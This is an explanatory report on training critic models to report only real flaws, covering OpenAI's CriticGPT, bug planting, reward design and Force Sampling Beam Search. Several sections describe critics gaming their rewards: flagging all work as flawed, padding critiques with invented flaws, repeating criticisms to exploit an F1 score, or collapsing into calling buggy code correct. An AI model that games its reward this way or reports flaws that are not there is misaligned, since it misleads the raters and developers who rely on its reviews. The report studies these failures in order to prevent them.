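# Training critic models to report only real flaws and to recognise correct work

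## What critics get wrong, and why training can make it worse

A critic model is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it, then reports what is wrong with the answer, gives a verdict on it, or both. The answer may be a program, a mathematical proof or a chat reply, and usually another language model wrote it. Some critics help the people who rate model outputs for training. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes one built at OpenAI, CriticGPT, which pointed out bugs to contractors. Other critics score outputs directly while another model trains. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) used a critic's score for a proof as the reward for the model that wrote it. Software teams also run critics over code changes before merging them.

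An invented flaw does damage in each of these settings. It can lead a human rater to abandon a correct judgment. It can also make the work itself worse. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer model that rejected a correct answer, 17, on irrelevant grounds involving the nine-point circle. The model that had written the answer then changed it to 7. When a critic supplies the training reward, *Checking the Checkers* (2026) finds that the kind of error matters more than the error rate. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the model in training can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse. In public bug reporting, *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the project behind curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, permanently closed its bug bounty after AI-generated submissions drove the share of confirmed reports below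 5%.

### Four outcomes

Work is either flawed or correct, and the critic either reports a flaw or does not.

| | Critic reports a flaw | Critic reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Work is flawed | Real flaw reported | Real flaw missed |
| Work is correct | False alarm | Correct clean verdict |

Names for these cells vary, which makes papers easy to misread. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, treat correct code as the positive class, so their "false negative" is correct code that the model rejects, which this report calls a false alarm.

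Current models tend to miss few real flaws, but some reject much correct work. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules in Verilog, a language for describing chips. Each pair had one correct and one buggy module for the same specification, and the models saw one module at a time and could not run it. Eleven of the 12 models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct modules. Mahmud also tried a majority vote over five samples for three commercial models, which did not help because all five votes were identical on 93–94% of items. The errors are therefore systematic, and fixing them requires changing the model or the way it answers.

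False alarms come in different sorts, and a short Python function is enough to show them:

```python
def mean(xs):
    """Return the average of a non-empty list of numbers."""
    total = 0
    for x in xs:
        total += x
    return total / len(xs)
```

The criticism "The division drops the fraction, so `mean([1, 2])` returns 1" is a hallucinated flaw, since running the function in Python 3 returns 1.5. "The loop could be `sum(xs)`" is a nitpick because it is true but hardly worth a reader's time. "The function crashes on an empty list" falls between the two. The crash is real, but the specification rules out empty lists, so the criticism relies on an invented requirement.

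Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations that five models gave for rejecting correct code. Nearly half (48%) alleged faulty logic, often with no input that would demonstrate it, and another 14% added a requirement to the task. Complaints about speed or style were rare. So on correct code, at least when the question is a plain yes or no, pedantry is a smaller problem than false claims of faulty logic. Pedantry still does harm. *ConceptRM* (2026) links trivial comments to "alert fatigue". It also notes that hallucinated comments lead junior developers to accept bad advice and senior developers to spend time disproving it.

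### Precision, recall and the base rate

Precision is the share of reported flaws that are real, and recall is the share of real flaws that the critic reports. A critic can usually raise recall at the expense of precision by reporting more flaws, or do the reverse by reporting fewer.

The harm done by a given false-alarm rate depends on how much of the work is flawed. Suppose a critic reviews 1,000 code changes, of which 100 contain a bug. It catches 80 of the 100, so its recall is 80%. It also wrongly flags 15% of the 900 clean changes, or 135. Only 80 of its 215 flags are real, so its precision is 37%, and a developer who follows up a flag will find nothing wrong nearly two times out of three.

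If the same critic reviewed 500 buggy and 500 clean changes, its precision would rise to 84% with no change in its behaviour. Balanced benchmarks therefore overstate critics' precision. In Mahmud's balanced test, GPT-5.4 rejected 28.9% of correct modules and missed 3.5% of bugs. If those rates carried over to the 1,000 changes above, its precision would be about 27%. Claude Haiku 5.5, which missed the same share of bugs but rejected only 1.8% of correct modules, would reach about 86%.

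The F-beta score folds precision (P) and recall (R) into one number:

F_β = (1 + β²) · P · R / (β² · P + R)

With β = 1, the Fβ score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays low if either is low. A β below 1 gives more weight to precision, and a β above 1 gives more to recall, so choosing β means deciding how many false alarms to accept for each bug caught. The critic in the example scores 0.51 on F1, 0.42 on F0.5 and 0.65 on F2.

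None of these measures counts correct clean verdicts, so the 765 clean changes that the critic rightly left alone affect neither precision nor recall. If a critic reports no flaws in a single correct program, both precision and recall are 0/0, which is undefined. Using F-beta as a per-item training reward therefore requires a separate rule for what reward to give when the critic reports nothing.

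### How the training works

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an output, a procedure assigns it a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes high-reward outputs more likely. The methods in this field differ mainly in how they assign the reward.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback bases the reward on people's opinions. The model writes several outputs for one prompt, and human raters score or rank them. People cannot rate every output of a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings, and then train the first model to earn high predicted ratings. The usual algorithm for training the first model is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which limits the size of each update. When the outputs are critiques, raters can judge things that no program computes, such as whether a complaint was worth making.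 But as McAleese and colleagues point out, raters may struggle to validate an obscure claim. If they give it credit anyway, the reward model learns to do the same.

Verifiable rewards replace the opinion with a program that compares a final answer with a known one, runs tests, or looks up a label. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes such deterministic checks from learned evaluators, whose scores can drift as models change. A critic can earn a verifiable reward by giving a verdict that matches a label, or by supplying a counterexample, an input on which the code under review fails. The check covers only what the program compares, so a check that compares verdicts doesn't test the critic's reasons.

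Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a way of turning rewards into updates. The model answers the same prompt several times, and each answer receives an "advantage":

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes answers more likely if they earn more than their group's average reward and less likely if they earn less. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of one program, and two earn 1 while six earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each critique's advantage is its reward minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, so the two good critiques get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each. Some versions omit the division. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the program contributes nothing to learning. In every version, critiques are compared with others of the same work, and a badly chosen reward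 can rank one that invents a flaw highest.

### When every training input is flawed

Flawed work is attractive as training material because raters and programs have something definite to check a critique against. Suppose a critic scores 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one, and a share q of the training items is flawed. A critic that calls everything flawed without reading it scores q on average. At q = 0.75, that is three quarters of the maximum score. At q = 1, it is the maximum, and a verdict of "no flaws" always scores 0, which is below the average of every GRPO group in which the verdicts differ. The critic also sees no correct programs until after training.

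Even a partial imbalance between correct and incorrect answers in the training data can bias a critic. *Towards Better RL Training Data Utilization via Second-Order Rollout* (2026) treats the verdict as a two-way classification, in which a model drifts toward the more common label, so it keeps correct and incorrect answers at 1:1. *Critique to Verify* (2025) stopped reward hacking (high reward without the intended skill) by balancing a training set in which about 75% of the solutions were wrong. In *CoVerRL* (2026), a small model trained as a verifier without balanced sampling came to reject nearly 100% of wrong answers but recognise almost none of the right ones. The paper's explanation involves the variety of the answers as well as their numbers. Right answers tended to share similar reasoning, while wrong ones varied widely, so the model learned much more about what wrong answers look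 like.

Repair models show a milder form of the same problem when they edit correct programs, because the edit implies a flaw that isn't there. Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *PreciseCoder*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on broken programs and rewarded it when its fixes passed the tests. When asked to fix correct programs, the model left 30.6% of them unchanged before training and 19.3% afterwards.

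### When only caught bugs count

If the reward measures only recall, the critic gains reward for each real flaw it names and loses none for false claims. Another claim may identify a real flaw and can never lower the score, so the best policy is to keep adding claims.

Penalising false claims discourages the critic from guessing. If reporting a real flaw earns a reward g and a false claim incurs a penalty c, a claim that is real with probability p is worth making only when p · g > (1 − p) · c, that is, when p > c / (g + c). If g and c are equal, the claim must be more likely true than not. If c is three times g, the claim must be more than 75% likely to be true. If there is no penalty, even a wild guess is worth making, because any chance of being right raises the expected reward.

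In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained models to compare two replies and explain which is better. They first rewarded the models for covering the points in a human critique, and the models learned to write too many criticisms. Benchmark performance fell while training reward rose. The team switched to F1, which penalises extra criticisms, but late in long training runs the models exploited the new reward by repeating identical criticisms, so the team had to add a check for repetition to the scoring prompt.

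*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) measures the effect of the same incentive in tool use, not in critics. A model rewarded only for making the necessary tool calls reached 98% recall at 20% precision. It made about 18 calls per question when about 3 were needed, and in 97% of cases it used up its allowance without answering.

McAleese and colleagues found that critiques with more claims are more likely to catch a bug, but that longer critiques contain more hallucinations and nitpicks. A rater who mainly checks whether a critique caught the bug will therefore favour critiques that make many claims.

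### When only the verdict counts

Balanced data and a penalty for wrong verdicts still leave a critic's reasons unchecked. If a GRPO group has eight critiques of a flawed proof, six might correctly judge it flawed, with three identifying the real gap and three describing a nonexistent gap somewhere else. All six receive the same reward and the same positive advantage, so training strengthens the imagined gap as much as the real one. Shao and colleagues identify this weakness in their own first reward, which could give a critic full marks for scoring a flawed proof correctly even if it invented the issues.

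A critic choosing between two replies can be right half the time by guessing, so a correct choice is weaker evidence of good reasoning than a correct numerical answer to a hard problem. Wang and colleagues measured how often a correct choice came with a flawed critique, and found rates of 26% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter open model. These figures are probably somewhat high, because critiques were judged by their similarity to a human critique, and a sound point that the human had not made could count as a failure.

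On code, critics do better on average, but their results vary widely. Mahmud audited 1,309 correct "buggy" verdicts and found that 94% cited the real defect. But Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the buggy modules buggy and correctly explained only 41% of them. A critic that rejects most code will catch most bugs, so its recall is weak evidence that it understood any of them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) therefore scores separately whether the verdict is correct and whether the critic named the error that experts found.

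### When "correct" pays too well

Rewarding critics for clean verdicts, the obvious correction, can make them report too few flaws. In the example of 1,000 changes, a reward for the right verdict would give 845 points to the working critic and 900 to one that never reported anything.

Tests make the problem harder, since they can show that a program is wrong but not that it is right. A reward based on tests therefore rewards the critic for answering "correct" on every buggy program whose bug the tests miss. Suppose that answer earns 0.8 with no further check, while a bug report earns 1 if its counterexample works and 0 otherwise. If the critic's counterexamples work 70% of the time, looking for the bug in such a program earns 0.7 on average, while answering "correct" earns 0.8 for certain. In general, if "correct" earns b, a proven bug earns r and an attempt succeeds with probability p, looking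 for the bug is worthwhile only when p · r exceeds b.

Below that line, GRPO reinforces the verdict "correct" on programs that are wrong. The critic then attempts fewer counterexamples and so gets less practice, which keeps p low. In *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026), runs just below the line ended with code models that reported a bug in at most 3% of deliberately mutated programs. Such a critic raises hardly any false alarms, so a team that tracks only the false-alarm rate would mistake the collapse for an improvement.

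## CriticGPT: human feedback on bugs planted by contractors

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues published their work on CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for the contractors who rated ChatGPT's answers. Both CriticGPT and the ChatGPT model they compared it with belonged to the GPT-4 family, so their results come from models that newer ones have long since replaced. The method is still worth knowing in detail. Contractors planted bugs in model-written code, so anyone rating a critique knew at least one bug it should mention.

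### The forerunner: critiques of summaries

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, trained earlier OpenAI critics on summaries that answered a question about a passage, such as what a story's setting was. Labellers wrote critiques and the model learned to imitate them, without reinforcement learning. The same model also learned to predict whether an answer had any flaw, and whether a given critique was valid and helpful. When asked for a critique, it had to produce one even if the answer was perfect, but the separate flaw score could be used to decide whether to ask.

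The team then had labellers list the flaws in summaries, either alone or with up to eight model-written critiques to read. Unaided labellers reported a flaw in 54% of the model-written summaries and gave them an average rating of 5.6 out of 7. Labellers who saw critiques reported one in 78% and gave an average rating of 4.9. These figures alone don't show that the critiques helped, because a labeller who believes false criticisms will also report more flaws and give lower ratings.

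To separate the two explanations, the team asked people to write summaries with a deliberate, well-hidden flaw and to record what it was. Labellers found the intended flaw 45% of the time with help and 27% without. The writers of these summaries judged 71% of the assisted critiques valid, against 73% of the unassisted ones, so the extra criticisms were about as sound as the ones labellers found alone.

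Jan Leike, who worked on both projects and managed the team behind CriticGPT, explained the reasoning in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. He said that to measure whether AI assistance works, researchers need real tasks that are hard for people to judge but have a known answer. Real tasks this hard rarely come with a known answer, but researchers can create one by altering a real response. In the trial he proposed, an evaluator sees either the original or the altered response and must work out which it is, or find the flaw. An evaluator who called everything flawed would get every original wrong. CriticGPT's training used the altered responses but left out most of the originals.

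### How contractors planted the bugs

McAleese and colleagues started from questions and answers in ChatGPT's training pipeline. They kept answers that were at least half Python by line count and took the largest block of code from each. A contractor edited the code to introduce a subtle bug, then described the bug as if reporting it in a code review. The paper illustrates this with a function that should return a list of *n* empty lists:

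```python
# before the edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[] for _ in range(n)]

# after the edit
def n_lists(n):
    return [[]] * n
```

For n = 3, both versions return `[[], [], []]`, so a quick look at the output doesn't expose the bug. But the list returned by the edited version contains the same inner list three times, so appending an item to one changes all three. The contractor explained this in the description of the bug.

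Contractors also ran a critic model on the altered code and checked that it missed the bug in at least one of three samples. If the critic found the bug in all three, they planted a trickier one. The team did not enforce this rule strictly, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both researchers and critics to find. The team updated the critic used for this check twice during data collection, so many of the bugs were hard for an early CriticGPT as well as for ChatGPT. The rule also makes the ratings more useful, because raters have little reason to prefer one critique to another when every critique mentions the bug.

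An edit might leave traces unrelated to the bug, such as a change of style. To check for this, the team trained classifiers to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small classifiers struggled, and accuracy rose smoothly with size, which suggests that the edits left no trace that was easy to detect. The team also looked at the 10% of cases in which the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, and critics still caught the planted bug in about 54% of them. Using this classifier to decide when the critic should stay silent, as Saunders and colleagues suggested doing with their flaw score, would have suppressed many good critiques.

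McAleese and colleagues give four reasons for planting bugs. When raters compare critiques of untouched answers, style affects their preferences, they may be unable to check obscure claims, and they may not notice an important problem that every critique missed. Many answers also have no severe flaw, which makes them less useful for improving critiques.

Raters who know about a planted bug can check whether each critique mentions it, but knowing that `[[]] * n` is wrong doesn't help them decide whether an obscure complaint about another line is true. The planted bug therefore gives them firm evidence about recall but very little about precision. The argument about answers without severe flaws also depends on the goal, because a critic that has to learn to recognise correct work needs those answers. The team did include some unmodified code, but the large majority of the training data contained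 a planted bug.

### What raters scored and what the critic was rewarded for

After planting a bug, the same contractor compared four critiques of the altered code. Three came from models, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. The contractor answered six questions about each critique on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Question about the critique | 1 | 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Did it point out the planted bug? | Definitely missed | Definitely included |
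| Did it miss any clear and severe problems? | Missing problems | All problems mentioned |
| Does it contain at least one nitpick? | No | Yes |
| Does it contain at least one fake problem? | No | Yes |
| How concise is it? | Very wordy | Very concise |
| How good is it relative to the others? | The worst | The best |

McAleese and colleagues justify the separate questions with an example of two critiques where it isn't obvious which is better. One correctly describes a serious bug but also makes a false claim, while the other makes no false claims but raises only two minor quibbles. Separate scores let researchers record the strengths of each without having to choose between them.

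The team trained the reward model to predict only the overall ranking, then used PPO to train the critic against it. They used the raters' answers about nitpicks and fake problems for evaluation, not as a separate part of the reward. A hallucinated flaw therefore lowered the critic's reward only if raters recognised it as false and ranked the critique lower because of it, and if the reward model then learned the pattern. The instructions told raters to favour critiques that were accurate, comprehensive and concise and that avoided nitpicks, but each rater decided how much a false claim should count against a critique that had caught the bug.

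The break-even rule for reporting a possible flaw, p > c / (g + c), assumed that every false claim incurs the penalty c. If raters recognise only a fraction d of false claims, the expected penalty falls to d · c, and the rule becomes:

p > d · c / (g + d · c)

If the reward g for a real flaw equals the penalty c for a recognised false claim, the threshold drops from 50% to 33% when raters recognise half of the false claims, and to 17% when they recognise one in five. It could be even lower, since a rater who believes a false claim may count it in the critique's favour.

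The paper does not measure d, but Maja Trębacz, one of its authors, later said in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that evaluating a newer OpenAI reviewer required very experienced software engineers. She said even they found it hard to tell whether a comment was correct when the code wasn't theirs. She also described comments on her own old code that she first thought were wrong and then, after an hour of digging, found to be right. So raters can make the opposite mistake too, and penalise a critic for a real flaw that they fail to understand. The programs CriticGPT reviewed were short, which makes checking easier, but its raters had mostly not written the code either.

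The overall score was also relative, so even if all three model-written critiques contained a fake problem, one still ranked above the other two. Including the contractor's own description probably reduced this problem, because it gave each comparison one critique that described a real bug and little else. But contractors usually rated their own critiques higher than independent raters did, so some of the description's advantage may have come from pride of authorship.

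The form has no question about whether the critic was right to report no flaws in correct code. On code with a planted bug, a critique that reported nothing had missed the bug, so it should have ranked at or near the bottom. On unmodified code, a rater who thought the program was correct could rank such a critique first, but had no reference to confirm that judgement. The critic could therefore be rewarded for correctly reporting no flaws, but only on unmodified code, which was a small part of the data, and only if the rater was confident and right.

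### Preferred to human critiques, with more invented flaws

McAleese and colleagues evaluated the critics on two sets of programs. One had planted bugs held out from training. The other had natural bugs, found in ChatGPT answers that a contractor had earlier given a low score while pointing out a clear problem. Because every program had a known flaw, the results show how often a critic adds false claims to its review of buggy code, but not how often it reports bugs in correct code.

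For comparison, contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT also wrote critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and took a median of about fifty minutes per program. They could run the code and consult manuals. Other contractors then compared the critiques without knowing who or what had written them. Their preferences on natural bugs were as follows.

| Comparison | Share preferring the first | 69% interval |
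|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT over an unaided contractor | 62.8% | 60.5–65.1% |
| Contractor with CriticGPT over an unaided contractor | 60.4% | 58.0–62.8% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% | 59.6–65.8% |

A 69% interval is narrower than the usual 95% one. The 95% interval for CriticGPT against unaided contractors would run from about 58% to 67%, still clearly above an even split. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time. CriticGPT had trained on bugs of this kind, and people also found them harder to spot.

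OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of the work, reports that CriticGPT's critiques were preferred to ChatGPT's 63% of the time, while the paper's abstract gives 63% for CriticGPT's critiques against those written by people. Both are correct, because the two results were nearly identical. The announcement also claims that people with CriticGPT "outperform those without help 60% of the time", but this figure is how often another contractor preferred the assisted critique, and it doesn't measure bugs caught.

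CriticGPT's critiques contained fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs than ChatGPT's, which OpenAI gives as one reason raters preferred them. McAleese and colleagues concede that CriticGPT's absolute rate was "still quite high". Human critiques contained far fewer than either model's, but raters still preferred CriticGPT's, so they were willing to accept some false or trivial claims in return for more complete critiques. The reward came from the same kind of overall judgement, so training probably taught the critic a similar tolerance.

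The human critiques were less complete mainly because people wrote fewer comments. McAleese and colleagues also mention gaps in the contractors' knowledge, for example of particular Python libraries, and the difficulty of some planted bugs.

In the published samples, CriticGPT sometimes mixed real and dubious complaints. One task asked for a function that opens a file at a given path but refuses any path outside `/safedir`. ChatGPT's code checked whether the absolute path started with `/safedir`. CriticGPT correctly pointed out that a similarly named directory would pass this check. For example, `/safedir2/notes.txt` starts with the same characters. CriticGPT also flagged symbolic links, which can point from inside the directory to a file outside it. But it then criticized the function for not allowing files to be opened for writing, which the task had not asked for. In another sample, on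 encryption code, at least one of CriticGPT's comments is a hallucinated bug, according to the caption, which doesn't identify which one.

Contractors working with the critic removed some of these claims but missed others. They started from a critique written by CriticGPT and often left its comments unchanged or deleted them, but less often reworded them or added their own. The resulting critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own. They had a lower rate of nitpicks and hallucinations than the model's critiques, but a higher rate than those written by contractors alone. OpenAI acknowledges that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing hallucinated flaws.

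### How far training improved the critic's judgement

In the headline results, CriticGPT combined the trained critic with Force Sampling Beam Search, which adjusts how many problems a critique raises. Without that search, the trained critic was more conservative than ChatGPT, with higher precision, but it could be less comprehensive on natural bugs. A critic can get this result by reporting fewer problems, so the comparison alone doesn't show better judgement.

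The comparison was also uneven because the production version of ChatGPT had been trained with much more data and compute. McAleese and colleagues trained a smaller-scale ChatGPT on a subset of its usual data, with a training duration and settings closer to CriticGPT's. CriticGPT without the search had both higher precision and higher recall than this model on natural bugs. This is better evidence that CriticGPT learned from the critique data to tell real flaws from imagined ones, since only requiring more confidence before reporting a flaw would normally have lowered recall.

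However, McAleese and colleagues compared performance on the two test sets and found that the critic had learned to omit many types of error that were rarer among the planted bugs. Such a critic makes fewer claims, and probably fewer false ones, but partly because it no longer reports some of the mistakes that models really make.

### Training without the planted bugs

To test whether planting bugs was worthwhile, the team trained critics only on comparisons of critiques of unmodified code. These critics did much worse on both natural and planted bugs in automated evaluations that used GPT-4 in place of human raters. The results were poor enough that the team did not present human evaluations of these models.

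McAleese and colleagues suspect that inconsistent ratings were the cause. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they had no reference bug, especially on low-scoring answers taken directly from ChatGPT's training data. They agreed much more when they had a planted bug to look for. A reward model trained on inconsistent rankings predicts quality less well, so the critic trains on a poorer reward.

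This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Removing planted bugs also removes many serious flaws from the training data, and the paper gives that as a separate reason for planting them. A critic trained on mostly sound code might be bad at finding bugs even if its raters agreed perfectly. To separate the two causes, an experimenter could train on natural bugs with expert descriptions, which would give raters a reference without anyone editing the code to add bugs.

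Contractors agreed significantly more about whether a critique included the reference bug than about its other attributes, such as whether it contained nitpicks. Most hallucinated flaws would appear in the parts of a critique that don't concern the reference bug. Contractors' judgements of those parts were less consistent, which makes it harder for a reward model to learn from them.

### The "flawless" training data

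One experiment applied CriticGPT to work that people believed to be correct. McAleese and colleagues took a large subset of ChatGPT's training data that a first contractor had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. They sampled one critique per answer from CriticGPT without the search procedure. If the critique identified a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the contractor said the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. In a separate check without critiques, second contractors rated only 6% of "flawless" answers similarly poorly.

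SiliconANGLE (2024) misreported the result, saying that CriticGPT had found errors in 24% of the "flawless" datasets. The 24% is a share of only the answers that the critic flagged, and the paper doesn't state how many it flagged. The confirmed problems would amount to 12% of the data if it flagged half of the answers, or 6% if it flagged a quarter. A second rater found problems in 6% of the data without a critique, but even if the critic only matched that share, it would still have saved work by narrowing the search.

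The other 76% of the flags did not lead to a substantially lower rating. Some probably pointed to real but minor flaws, and others were nitpicks or inventions. A few may have pointed to serious flaws that the reviewing contractor failed to recognise. The published result doesn't separate these cases, so 76% is not a hallucination rate. Still, someone checking these flags for serious problems would have failed to find one about three times out of four.

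Part of this is a base-rate effect, since serious flaws are uncommon in data that has already passed one inspection. If 6% of the answers were seriously flawed, a flag from the critic raised the odds of a serious flaw about fivefold, from 6:94 to 24:76. A critic with 80% recall would produce this result if it also flagged about 16% of the answers without a serious flaw. But the true share of seriously flawed answers may be higher, because unaided raters miss things. If it were 12%, a flag would raise the odds only 2.3 times, and a critic with the same 80% recall would be flagging about 35% of the answers without a serious flaw. In both cases, a flag made a serious flaw more likely but was a poor basis for action without a human check.

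The comparison between 24% and 6% is also weakened because the contractors who produced the higher figure saw a critique arguing that something was wrong, and some may have accepted a false claim. Saunders and colleagues warned that misleading critiques of good outputs may be indistinguishable from good critiques of poor ones, and they used deliberate flaws to get around the problem. The "flawless" data contained no planted flaws, so the contractors' judgements were the only evidence that the problems were real. Neither part of the test measured the accuracy of clean verdicts, since contractors reviewed the flagged answers and the paper gives no figure for how many of the unflagged ones were sound.

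When the team prioritised answers whose critiques the reward model had scored highly, contractors were more likely to find a problem, and the critiques contained fewer hallucinations. The reward model had evidently learned something from the human rankings about which complaints were real, even though no one had trained it on that question directly.

### No help on competition code

McAleese and colleagues also tested whether critiques improved human decisions when the right answer was known. They used problems similar to those in DeepMind's Code Contests, a collection of competitive-programming tasks with test suites. For each problem, they found one solution that passed the tests and one that failed, and sampled a critique of each. Contractors saw both solutions and both critiques, and had twenty minutes to pick the correct solution without running any code.

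The critiques gave no significant help. To be useful, the critic had to object more convincingly to the failing solution than to the passing one, so inventing flaws in the passing solution could cancel out the benefit of finding a real bug in the other. The paper reports only the contractors' choices, so it is unclear how often that happened. McAleese and colleagues found that the critic could not spot the bugs. They suspect this was because they had sampled many solutions to get pairs that were hard for people to tell apart, but only one critique per solution. The critic was also an early version without the search procedure. A better critic might therefore still help, but this is the paper's only test in which programs known to pass a test suite were part of the task, and CriticGPT's success on planted bugs did not carry over to it.

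### Planted bugs and natural ones

McAleese and colleagues' main caveat about their method is that planted bugs differ from the mistakes models make on their own. Planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The natural bugs in the evaluation were easier to find because a contractor had already caught each of them once. Neither test set represents the natural bugs that people overlook, which are the ones human raters most need a critic to find. The "flawless" data probably contained many of these bugs, but it had no reference to confirm which of a critic's complaints were right.

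The team proposed training models to plant the bugs, hoping these would be closer to the errors models make naturally. Leike had raised the same possibility in his talk, but noted that a critic similar to the system that planted the flaw may recognise the kind of change AI systems make when asked to introduce one. The critic would then score well without having learned to judge the work.

CriticGPT's evaluations also used short, self-contained programs with bugs that a comment could locate in one place. The team did not measure whether ChatGPT wrote better code after training on ratings made with the critic's help, because the experiment would have cost too much. They assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but noted that a critic could replace some human biases with consistent biases of its own. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen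 and colleagues (2025) later credited CriticGPT with shaping the methods behind OpenAI's code reviewer, but said it was designed for simpler tasks and was unsuitable for practical deployment.

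## Force Sampling Beam Search: setting how much a critic reports without retraining

Longer critiques catch more bugs but contain more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws. McAleese and colleagues also found this trade-off across models, with those that hallucinated bugs more often catching more of the planted and natural ones. A critic can therefore look better at finding bugs just because it reports more flaws.

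The trade-off persists in models newer than CriticGPT. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares a review tool of that name with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on 200 pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase). In its highest-recall run, Claude Code wrote 4,580 comments, about 23 per pull request, and reached 28.9% recall at 7.2% precision. OpenCodeReview, running on Claude Opus 4.6, reached 20.0% recall at 33.9% precision. Claude Code appears to have used the same model in that run, since its F1 works out at 11.57%, the paper's figure for Claude Code with Opus 4.6. So the software around a model can change how much it reports without any change to the model.

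Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS), which Maja Trębacz proposed and built for CriticGPT, controls how much a trained critic reports without retraining it. The critic generates many critiques of different lengths, and FSBS picks one using a formula with an adjustable weight on length.

### How the search works

CriticGPT's critiques consist of comments, each attached to a passage quoted from the answer, which McAleese and colleagues call a highlight. The search forces the critic to add highlights and compares the results using the reward model, which was trained on contractors' rankings of critiques.

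1. Start the critique with the marker that opens a quotation, so that the critic has to quote a passage and comment on it. Sample four critiques from this starting point.
2. Score the four with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Delete the end-of-text marker from each of the two, along with the last paragraph if it contains no highlight. Add another opening quotation marker and sample four continuations of each.
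4. Keep the best two again and continue in the same way, for four rounds of sampling in all.
5. From the critiques of all four rounds, choose the one with the highest value of rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights.

The first round produces four critiques from one starting point. Each of the three later rounds produces four critiques from each of two starting points, so the total is 4 × [2 × 3 + 1] = 28. The deletion in the third step is there because CriticGPT tends to end with a general remark that the issues need fixing, which would make no sense in the middle of a critique.

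The length modifier is the number of reward-model points that each additional highlight is worth. Suppose one critique scores 2.1 with three highlights and another scores 1.6 with five. With a modifier of 0.1, their totals are 2.4 and 2.1, so the first ranks higher. With a modifier of 0.5, the totals are 3.6 and 4.1, so the second ranks higher. At 0.25 they tie at 2.85, because the two extra highlights add exactly the half point that separates the scores.

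A critique of medium length may not be selected at any modifier. A third candidate with four highlights and a score of 1.9 would win for modifiers between 0.2 and 0.3. With a score of 1.8, it would never win, because one of the other two has a higher total at every setting.

The bonus is the same whether a highlight leads to a real flaw or an imagined one. The effect is easiest to see in the break-even rule for reporting a possible flaw, where a real flaw earns g and a false claim costs c. If every claim also earns a bonus m, a claim that is real with probability p is worth making when:

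p > (c − m) / (g + c)

With g and c both equal to 1, a bonus of 0.5 lowers the threshold from 50% to 25%. This is only an approximation, because the real reward model scores a critique as a whole, but it shows that a higher modifier lets through claims that are less likely to be true. The reward model limits this effect, since a long critique still needs a good score to be selected.

The modifier affects only the final choice, so the same 28 critiques can serve every setting. McAleese and colleagues tried four values, chosen to match the 10th, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles of critique length in the search. With the trained critic, the selected critiques averaged two, three, four and five highlights respectively. Most of the results reported under the name CriticGPT use the third setting, which averaged four highlights.

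### The trade-off curve

For each setting, McAleese and colleagues measured how often critiques of the natural bugs were comprehensive and how often they contained false or trivial complaints. Higher settings increased both, so choosing a setting means trading comprehensiveness against such complaints. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques achieved a better trade-off than any setting did alone.

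Without the search, the trained critic was more precise than ChatGPT but could be less comprehensive, which the team attributes to its greater caution and to less training compute. The search recovered some of the lost coverage for both planted and natural bugs, probably because the trained critic often stopped while it still had valid complaints to make, and the forced quotations made it continue.

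The search helped ChatGPT less than it helped CriticGPT. It made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but no setting gave them high precision. ChatGPT averaged four to seven highlights across the four settings, and its shortest critiques were about as long as CriticGPT's at the standard setting. The reward model can only choose among the 28 critiques it receives, so if they all contain doubtful claims, the one it chooses will too. The search could not replace training, which had changed the complaints CriticGPT produced.

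The search also depends on the reward model's accuracy. Picking the highest of 28 scores favours good critiques, but also critiques that the reward model overrates. The reward model might overrate plausible false claims, because contractors had judged everything except the planted bug inconsistently.

McAleese and colleagues could draw the curve but not say which point on it was best for training. To find out, they would have had to collect a separate set of human ratings with the critic at each setting, train a model on each set and compare the models, which was too expensive. The best setting probably depends on who reads the critiques. A contractor who has to examine the whole answer anyway can check several doubtful comments, while a developer with dozens of changes to merge may stop reading the critiques.

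### No setting for correct work

Every candidate in the search starts with a forced quotation and so comments on at least one passage. The search therefore cannot give a clean verdict by returning no comments, although McAleese and colleagues do not discuss this consequence of their procedure. Even a large negative modifier would only make it choose a critique with a single highlight. A comment could in principle say that the quoted passage is fine, but comments in this format are meant to describe problems, and the reward model was trained mostly on critiques of buggy code.

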